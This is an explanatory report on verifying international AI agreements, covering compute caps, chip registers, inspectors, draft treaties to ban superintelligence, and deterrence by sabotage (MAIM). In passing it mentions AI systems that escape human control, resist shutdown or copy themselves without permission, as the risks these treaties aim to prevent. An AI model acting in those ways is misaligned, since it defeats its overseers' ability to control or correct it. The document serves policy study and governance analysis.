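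Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, it would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021. The number needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so by the same formula a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

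The main weakness is the transcript. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions of the re-running test, and nobody had ruled out that a developer willing to spend heavily could forge a convincing transcript. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs. Discovering a run 30 days after it ends might be too late if the result is an AI that nobody can control. Shavit suggests that, to catch a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors could set their detection threshold at a fraction of that limit, which would mean checking more chips.

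### Later designs for checking what chips do

Baker and colleagues broke the problem into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

- The country has described its declared computing accurately.
- That computing complies with the rules.
- The known data centres have done no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large data centres or collections of chips that it has not declared.

Anyone trying to cheat would lie about whichever of the four claims inspectors are worst at checking, so strong evidence for three is of little use if the evidence for the fourth is weak. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed six independent layers of verification, each able to cover all four claims. Three of the layers are technical.

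Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what they compute. But the inspecting government would have to trust hardware that a company in a rival country might have designed. Researchers with small budgets have also repeatedly broken the security of leading firms' products. If four million H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

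The other two technical layers use separate devices, which engineers could fit to existing chips and both governments could examine in advance. One kind would record samples of the data passing between chips. The other would measure power use and similar physical signs to check whether the chips had done more work than their owner declared. These devices are easier to trust but less precise, so small violations could fall within the margin of error. Close monitoring might also require millions of them.

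*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to use fewer devices. Inspectors would record the traffic on the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The record would provide raw evidence for later checks, but it would not help find undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart favoured a simpler approach for agreements that forbid large training runs but let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would divide a data centre's chips into groups, perhaps of 128, and allow only slow connections between groups. Training a large model across many groups requires moving a lot of data in and out of each one, while answering users' questions requires moving little. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would have to check that nobody changed the wiring.

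A more ambitious option is to enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor that monitors the chip's work and can disable the chip. Such a device could enforce rules as well as check compliance, which could prevent violations that inspectors would otherwise discover too late. But whoever controlled the devices would have power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

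### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

The other three layers rely on people. Large AI projects have been hard to keep secret from their own staff because they involve so many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts don't include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Inspectors could regularly interview staff in person, which would make it harder for an employer to stop staff from reporting a violation. Keeping to an agreed list of questions would limit the risk of exposing trade secrets.

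Governments could also reward whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. The comparison understates the danger of exposing a secret government project, since the informant may risk prison and not just a career.

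Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could begin quickly. They can reveal almost any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre or tampering with a monitoring device. Their reliability depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. That reliability will decline if AI agents take over more of the work, since fewer people will know about violations.

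National intelligence agencies provide the last layer of verification. They can intercept messages, recruit informants, and search customs and bank records for unexplained purchases of chips. None of this requires the other country's consent, and the agencies already exist. But they often cannot publish their evidence without exposing their sources, so other governments may not believe them, particularly after the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

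### What a computing cap permits

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If developers achieve 40% of that rate, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. If an agreement forbade training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a run at the limit would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, which a developer could spread over a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time.

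Algorithms also improve, so that developers can produce an equally capable model with less computing. The table shows how long it would take to train a model that at first requires 10²⁴ FLOP, and how long it would take after a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| Chips | At first (10²⁴ FLOP) | After a tenfold gain (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |

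If training were capped at 10²⁴ FLOP and algorithms then became ten times more efficient, a developer just below the cap could build a model that would previously have needed almost 10²⁵ FLOP. The same cap would therefore permit far more capable AI. To keep the original limit on capability, governments would have to lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

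Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate of about threefold progress a year, or roughly tenfold in two years. They warned that progress could speed up if AI took over more of the research. Chips also improve, so the same money buys more computing each year.

The level of the cap also determines which methods can enforce it. Satellites can't reliably detect sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, but a site of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Enforcing a cap that low would therefore depend mainly on tracking chips. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, the same site would need about eight years to exceed the cap, so satellites would be much more useful. But a high cap leaves less room for algorithms to improve before permitted models become dangerous.

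Baker and colleagues doubt that any cap could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could extend that time by limiting chip production or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, but the economic cost would be considerable.

### What chip counts can miss

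Most proposals focus on *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, because it has usually needed the most computing. Developers then improve the model through further training, called *post-training*, and put it to use. Both later stages can take much less computing than pre-training. If post-training can make a permitted model dangerous, a cap on pre-training will not prevent that. Inspectors have even less chance of controlling a dangerous model whose weights are already in circulation.

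Developers can also split a training run across sites, which is called *distributed training*. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers are learning to do this over slower connections. As the technique improves, inspectors will have to consider all the chips that one developer or government controls, wherever they are. Tracking individual chips in a register can therefore work better than searching for large buildings. Interviews can help too, because a scattered project is likely to involve many people.

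AI that conducts AI research could improve the efficiency of algorithms faster than diplomats can revise a treaty. AI might also help inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine a company's code and report only whether the company followed the rules. Both sides could then wipe the auditors' memory so that, unlike human inspectors, they would retain no trade secrets. The two governments would first have to agree that the auditing AI was competent and had no hidden loyalty.

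Military secrecy may be harder to overcome than any of these technical problems, because governments are least willing to admit inspectors to the sites that most worry their rivals. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, since this would make later inspections much harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic about checking work in data centres, but they see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which inspectors could hardly examine without learning how the weapons work.

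### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can detect

Shavit compares AI chips to centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for either reactor fuel or a bomb. Nuclear inspectors can tell which from tiny traces of the uranium, because these show how highly it was enriched. AI inspectors would lack this advantage, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has been forecasting the weather, unless there is a trustworthy log of its use.

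Chips should be easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Nuclear plants process powders, liquids and gases, so even honest accounts of their material contain measurement errors.

Nuclear inspectors are much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Western intelligence agencies knew about Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such agencies too.

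Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. They also visit commercial factories, because ordinary industry uses some of the same chemicals, and this work resembles the inspection of AI data centres. But declarations can be incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

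The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows any member to demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of earlier security agreements, recommends such inspections for AI. They would deter cheating only if governments were willing to request them, and accusing a powerful country strains relations with it.

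A treaty to prevent superintelligence would need to find secret projects more reliably than either of these systems, since missing one could be fatal. But a data centre with 100,000 chips is far harder to hide than a laboratory that makes nerve agents.

Stricter inspections are not always better, because countries may refuse to accept them. Shavit draws this lesson from the history of arms control, and it fits the collapse of the 2001 talks on inspecting biological laboratories. Much of the research therefore concerns ways to prove compliance without revealing models or data.

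### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart made the most detailed estimates of how long each method would take to design and introduce. They had little confidence in most of these estimates, and they assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Method | Intrusiveness | Estimated time, from 2024 | Ready in 2026? |
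|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Low | Under 1 year | Yes |
| Satellite searches | Low | Under 1 year | Yes, for large sites |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Moderate to high | Under 1 year | Yes, but reliability is unclear |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | High | Under 2 years | Yes, where governments allow it |
| Location signals from chips | Low to moderate | 2 to 4 years | Not securely |
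| Sensors for power use and data traffic | High | 1 to 3 years | Not as proof of compliance |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Moderate to high | 1 to 5 years | No |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Moderate | 1 to 6 years | No |
| Secure add-on hardware for chips | High | 2 to 5 years | No |

Baker and colleagues likewise found that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon while the technical layers needed much more research, though they gave no dates. Harack and colleagues, at Oxford and other institutions, thought governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Their plan would use simple, purpose-built monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides had checked.

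A serious effort to develop verification methods had not begun when Baker and colleagues wrote. They identified grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure add-on hardware, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for similar work after a 2025 announcement. A single large training project costs far more than these grants. Scher and Thiergart had estimated how soon verification methods could be ready if governments were determined to develop them. Two years after those estimates, most of the methods that could have been ready by now are not, because governments never showed that determination.

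On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). An agreement signed in late 2026 would therefore have to begin with registers, satellites, interviews and inspectors inside data centres. It would need to be more intrusive, or forbid more, than one signed after the technical methods had matured.

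## Draft treaties to stop superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several people have drafted complete treaties that would give inspectors the agreed rules they need to check compliance. These drafts would forbid anyone to build the most powerful kinds of AI, whereas most earlier proposals would have regulated how companies build powerful AI.

### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading company paused, and in July Musk announced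 his own AI company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. By then he had lost hope that a small team would work out how to build a safe superintelligence in time. A week later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a *Time* essay, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power used for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for violence. His defenders answered that he meant states enforcing an agreement, as they might enforce one on nuclear weapons.

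The cap on training compute was the first of these ideas to be drafted as a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who had also helped design MAGIC, the exclusive international laboratory, proposed it in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The treaty would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above 10²¹. GPT-4 was already public and had been trained with more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit, so the treaty, read literally, would have required its members to withdraw it.

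Miotti's draft was weak on enforcement. Members would report their own chips, take their suspicions to the UN Security Council, and negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency that could check compliance. The treaty would take effect once two countries had ratified it, and any member could leave on six months' notice.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI released *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the book. The draft proposed an International Superintelligence Agency, whose governing council of fifteen countries would decide most questions by majority vote. Two months later MIRI proposed a revised version that gave control to two governments.

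### An agreement between two governments

Four MIRI researchers, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, wrote the revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It appeared in November 2025 and again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. It has fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

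| | Miotti's treaty, 2023 | The book's treaty, September 2025 | MIRI's agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervised training | Above 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Who decides | An agency still to be negotiated | Fifteen countries, mostly by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |
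| Use of force | Not mentioned | Last resort | Last resort |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. They could add other countries later. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general whom the Council appoints. In an emergency the director-general could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

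The draft centres on the United States and China because they lead the field. The researchers estimate that an American halt alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would not have to sign, because it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA.

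Requiring consensus should make the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept, but it also lets each country veto inspections on its own territory and block a ruling that it had broken the agreement. Any member could request a challenge inspection, and if the Council approved, the host country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Under the book's draft, a majority of the fifteen council members could have overruled either country's objection.

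Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power watching the other. The technical body would give both governments all its data, and each would run its own checks through its intelligence agencies. An American president might therefore have good evidence that China was cheating but no way to obtain a ruling. The president would then have to tolerate the cheating, leave the agreement or use force.

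### Limits on training and chips

The agreement would treat training runs differently according to their size:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing one further.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause it.
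- Smaller runs would need no permission.

The technical body could make exceptions, for instance for medical systems, self-driving cars and safety tests.

Developers had passed the upper limit well before MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Unlike Miotti's treaty, MIRI's agreement would let people keep using these models.

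Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would stop making AI chips.

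If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off. These shutdowns could be expensive at first, because most methods for proving what a chip has computed are not ready. Some data centres that only run existing models could avoid a shutdown by using slow connections between groups of chips.

The researchers chose 16 chips because that many would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ if they ran efficiently with low-precision arithmetic. The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower arithmetic. The researchers admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

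### The research ban

The most unusual part of the agreement is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms would undo a limit on computing. They assume algorithms improve about threefold a year, but a single invention can do more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

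Without this ban, better algorithms could make the proposed limit on training ineffective. The largest known training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit. By a rough calculation, if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce an equally capable model in less than six years. In about ten years, 16 unmonitored chips could do it in a week. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so the treaty would have to slow research on algorithms as well as training.

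Article VIII would restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Member states would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing research that the technical body banned. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The book's earlier draft was stricter. It restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and allowed inspectors to monitor the whereabouts of former AI researchers. The later version would allow monitoring only of where they work.

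Inspectors might be able to watch the most important researchers because there are few of them. The leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the best models. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the basic knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people could try out a new approach on ordinary computers unnoticed.

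A rule against publishing better ways to train AI could conflict with the American constitutional right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this violates that right, and a rule on AI training methods would affect far more people.

### Getting in and getting out

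The researchers don't expect governments to sign all this at once, and they sketch a path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, warn each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems every year. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The full agreement would come in the fourth stage, giving the world time to solve the safety problems before building superintelligence in the last stage.

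Moving in stages is more realistic than an immediate ban, but it is slow. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took nine years of intermittent talks, and the researchers warn that delay makes AI harder to control. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process.

Under the agreement, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. All members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working.

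A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and the remaining members could still use force against it afterwards. A small country that left would therefore lose its AI industry. It is much less clear who could make the United States or China give up its chips. The researchers mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters.

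### Article XII and the risk of war

Article XII allows any member to take *protective actions* against a government or group that is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be used to annex territory or overthrow a government. The attacking country would publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

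One country could decide alone that the evidence was good enough to attack. The Council would review the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could then veto criticism of its own conduct. The agreement also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. On a literal reading, a country that never signed could be attacked for a training run half the size of DeepSeek-V3's, although the attack would still have to be proportionate.

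Scher and colleagues defend the article as a way to deter governments that do not share MIRI's fears. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring wealth and victory has no reason to respect a ban, but may still be afraid of losing an expensive data centre. Scher and colleagues add that, even without a treaty, states already attack or sabotage programmes they consider dangerous, as in the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that a written rule makes the threat clearer and limits its misuse. MIRI presents the whole agreement as a way to avoid war, since inspections and talks would give frightened governments other options to try first.

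None of the targets in those examples had nuclear weapons. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* also objected that states stopped most nuclear proliferation without signing a treaty to bomb suspected reactors, and thought such a treaty would be "very incendiary". Other critics argue that if China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States banned AI research, the United States would almost certainly refuse, and that there is little reason to expect China to behave differently.

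The legal argument is also weak. Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this right to imminent attacks, but few accept it against a danger that might be years away and that the target does not intend. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so the members could not lawfully give themselves a right to bomb a country that had not joined, though governments sometimes break the Charter anyway.

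The threat is least believable against the United States and China, the two countries best placed to build superintelligence, and most believable against a weak country with a few data centres. If either the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between racing and risking a nuclear war, and the agreement would do little to make that choice easier.

### The costs MIRI concedes

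Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, risk leaks through inspection, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think these drawbacks are smaller than the danger. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against disasters that are far less likely and far smaller.

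Existing models and specialised tools would preserve some of the benefits. During a halt lasting decades, people would still go without whatever cures and income better general-purpose AI would have produced, and some would die who might have lived. The extropians raised the same objection to drug regulation.

Only the United States would give up a lead under the agreement, while China would gain an equal say over a field in which it is behind. China therefore has an ordinary strategic reason to sign, and American opponents could call the agreement a Chinese scheme to slow the United States. MIRI answers that a lead is worth nothing if the winner loses control of what it builds, but this will persuade only people who already think loss of control is likely.

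To limit leaks, inspectors would read code and data under supervision and could not remove storage devices. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the agreement easier to accept but weaken the checks where a secret project is most likely.

Governments could abuse a system that gathers chips into a few places, watches training runs and keeps track of researchers. The researchers proposing it reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, the surveillance would have served no purpose.

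### Outside criticism

Sceptics of international law say that a flawed ban would be worse than none, because honest countries would stop while others secretly carried on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A secret AI project would probably be easier to find than a biological weapons programme, since it would need thousands of chips, though better algorithms would gradually reduce that number. Even when a treaty fails, delay has some value; North Korea, for example, tested its first bomb 21 years after joining the NPT.

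Countries that never sign are a related problem. MIRI concedes that a halt by only some countries cannot remove the danger and would slow the most careful developers first. Its main response is to withhold chips from countries that stay out. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, almost no one else could make advanced chips, and those already outside the agreement would wear out. Members would also get access to shared computing and refuse to buy AI services from non-members. This is a good answer for most of the world, but it assumes that China has joined, which is the hardest part.

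Some safety researchers would use the same controls on chips to slow and supervise AI development rather than halt it. They argue that more capable AI could help solve the safety problem, and that an agreement might collapse if it had to last thirty years. Scher and colleagues answer that early human-level AI may be neither trustworthy nor capable enough for this work, and that relying on a more capable system would be more dangerous. Both plans need the same chip registers and inspectors, so governments could put these in place first and decide later whether to halt development or slow it.

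Developments in AI since the draft was written may have weakened it more than its critics have. The researchers allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They wrote that if a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more intrusive. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, and says that the leading companies are removing people from AI development. An agreement signed now would probably need to control how models are used as well as how they are trained.

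### Campaigns and polls

Public campaigns made much less detailed proposals. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and several former heads of state. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on strong enforcement. The organisers gave examples, such as launching nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission, but left governments to choose the prohibitions. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement.

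A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They include Hinton and Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, once the most senior American military officer. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also notes the support of Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. The range of signatories is remarkably wide, but the text they agreed on is very short and does not mention inspections, China or the use of force.

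The institute released a poll of American adults with the statement. In the poll, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could make it safe and control it. Only 5% favoured unregulated development. The wording probably increased support for restrictions, because few people will say they want an AI that nobody has shown to be safe, and "unregulated" is an unattractive name for the alternative. Still, the 64% total is evidence that Americans want proof of safety first, which is close to what the statement asks.

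A later poll measured support for an actual bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would ban AI that can surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, and would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. In a Data for Progress survey of over 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Because the bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the result doesn't show how popular either would be alone. Neither poll shows how many Americans would accept a ban that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

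ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti now runs, focuses on persuading legislators. By its own count, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026 (ControlAI, 2026). More than 100 British lawmakers supported it by December 2025, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary (California Insider, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). By June 2026, it had more than 150 supporters across Britain and Canada.

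The British legislators signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The Canadian legislators signed one calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. A British signature is therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty like MIRI's.

The meetings seem to have mattered more than public pressure. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, attributes roughly five to ten of the parliamentary supporters to them. The campaign also led to an amendment in the House of Commons that would create legal powers to deal with catastrophic AI risks, though the House had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. Even if the amendment passed,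 Britain could not by itself stop American or Chinese companies from building superintelligence.

### What would end a ban

Most of these proposals would allow their bans to end one day, but they differ on who would decide. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, but names nobody to judge whether they have been met. Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, the new international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely itself. The agency would then both develop the technology and certify it as safe.

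Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the ban. Safety researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong protection against misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the first such system. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. These are only suggestions in the draft, so the Executive Council would decide. If its membership had not grown, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place forever, and the two together could end it even if every other country objected.

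Whoever decided whether to lift the ban would lack direct evidence that doing so was safe. While the ban lasted, researchers could test their control methods only on weaker systems, and those methods may fail on an AI that can outwit its makers. At some point people would have to rely on theory or agree to raise the limits gradually and observe the results.

A government could also end the ban early out of fear that a secret project was under way abroad. The researchers acknowledge that such a government would have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

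## Strategies that do without a global authority, 2023 to 2026

A treaty to halt superintelligence would need both the United States and China, and by late 2026 neither had agreed to one. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore look for protection that states or companies can provide without a global authority. Others doubt the danger, or think a global authority would be worse than the risk.

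### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival finished a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. A threatened government would try to wreck the project first, and because several governments could do so, none could count on finishing its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

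They describe an escalation ladder, which a state would climb only as far as it had to:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the power supply or cooling of the data centre.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, at the risk of a wider war.

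They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM echoes *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford sets out the parallel in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, but MAIM threatens to stop a weapon before it exists, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. This makes MAIM more like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then started a larger and more secret programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that sabotage could slow the most advanced AI projects for a while but is unlikely to stop progress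 permanently.

Critics mainly object that a state may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed the red line. Unlike a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else, a bid for superintelligence may look like an ordinary training run. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. It also doubts that sabotage could reliably keep a rival from making progress, which would make the threat less credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or might mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly.

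False alarms could be common even with accurate spying. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of fifty large AI projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and that a spy service has a 90% chance of recognising it and a 5% chance of mistaking each harmless project for one. On average, the service will raise 0.9 true alarms and 2.45 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. The same problem arises whenever harmless projects greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

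Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They maintain that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. Unclear red lines are also less unusual than the critics imply. During the Cold War, NATO never said exactly which Soviet advance would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and the uncertainty may have encouraged caution. But a Soviet commander knew whether his tanks had crossed a border, whereas an AI company may not know in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.

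MIRI accepts that MAIM describes the strategic situation correctly, and its own draft treaty also relies on the threat of force. The treaty would tie that threat to published training limits and let inspectors check compliance, which would reduce false alarms. Inspection matters more as AI projects become harder to hack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence still has an advantage over an open race, because each side's threats slow the other. It could also give the two sides time to negotiate if a catastrophe seemed imminent and no agreement existed.

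### Winning first

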